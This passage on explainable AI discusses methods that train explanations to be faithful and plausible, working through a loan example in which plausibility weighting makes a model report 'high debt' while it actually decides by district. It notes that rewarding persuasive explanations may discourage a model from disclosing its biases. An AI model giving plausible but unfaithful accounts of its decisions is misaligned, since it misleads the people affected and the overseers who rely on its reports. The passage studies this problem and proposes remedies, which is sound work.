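Some methods train explanations to be faithful and plausible at the same time. UNIREX, a 2022 method for models that highlight words in a text, combines three goals in one loss:

total loss = label loss + a × faithfulness loss + b × plausibility loss

The faithfulness loss depends on how the model's prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed, or when the model receives only those words. The plausibility loss compares the model's highlights with those made by people. The developer chooses a and b. Kamp and colleagues describe a related method from 2024 that adds loss terms for faithfulness measures, such as sufficiency, while training language models to explain. This method outperformed other ways of guiding the models.

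Whether the two goals conflict depends on whether training can change the decision. Take a fixed model that refuses people because of their district, when experts would cite debt. If q is the probability that the explanation output gives to "high debt", and 1 − q the probability it gives to "district", the last two terms are

−a log(1 − q) − b log q

This is smallest when q = b / (a + b). With equal weights, each reason gets a probability of 50%. If plausibility has three times the weight of faithfulness, "high debt" gets 75%, and a system that reports the most likely reason will always give this unfaithful one. Adjusting the weights cannot produce a single reason that is faithful to this model and also matches the expert's.

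If training can also change how the model decides, a better solution is for the model to start using debt, which makes "high debt" both faithful and plausible. Li and colleagues similarly suggest fine-tuning a model so that its behaviour matches an explanation that is right in principle but not yet true of the model. If officers did decide by debt, this change should also make the model better at predicting their decisions. If the label is actual repayment, however, the change could reduce accuracy when the district is a useful predictor.

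The reward has to measure the model's own behaviour. Cheah and colleagues criticise MARIO, a 2023 method that rewards explanations that help an outside model reach the correct answer. Such a reward favours persuasive reasons and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases.

Experts can also write explanations in advance, and software can choose among them by measuring the model. A bank's officers, for example, could write a plain sentence for each factor the model uses, such as "You have lived at your current address for less time than most people we lend to." They would write one sentence per factor instead of one reason per application, and the explanation would be faithful if the measurement was right. This would not help with a factor that nobody can put into plain words, such as one of the 5,000 chemical measurements in the odour data.

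### Giving two explanations

A bank could instead keep the two kinds of explanation separate and label them clearly. For the model based on district, an officer would see:

- Main influence on the model's decision: district
- Reason an officer would probably give: high debt

The first comes from measurement and the second from training on officers' records. Only the first could go in the legal notice for an automated refusal. The second would show the officer what to check in the file. If the officer then considered the debt and decided independently, "high debt" could become the actual reason.

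Two explanations take longer to read, and a hurried reader might notice only the more familiar one. But a disagreement between them reveals a problem that neither would show alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, every refusal by the two-output model would show "district" beside a reason about debt, so reading one refusal would reveal the fault.
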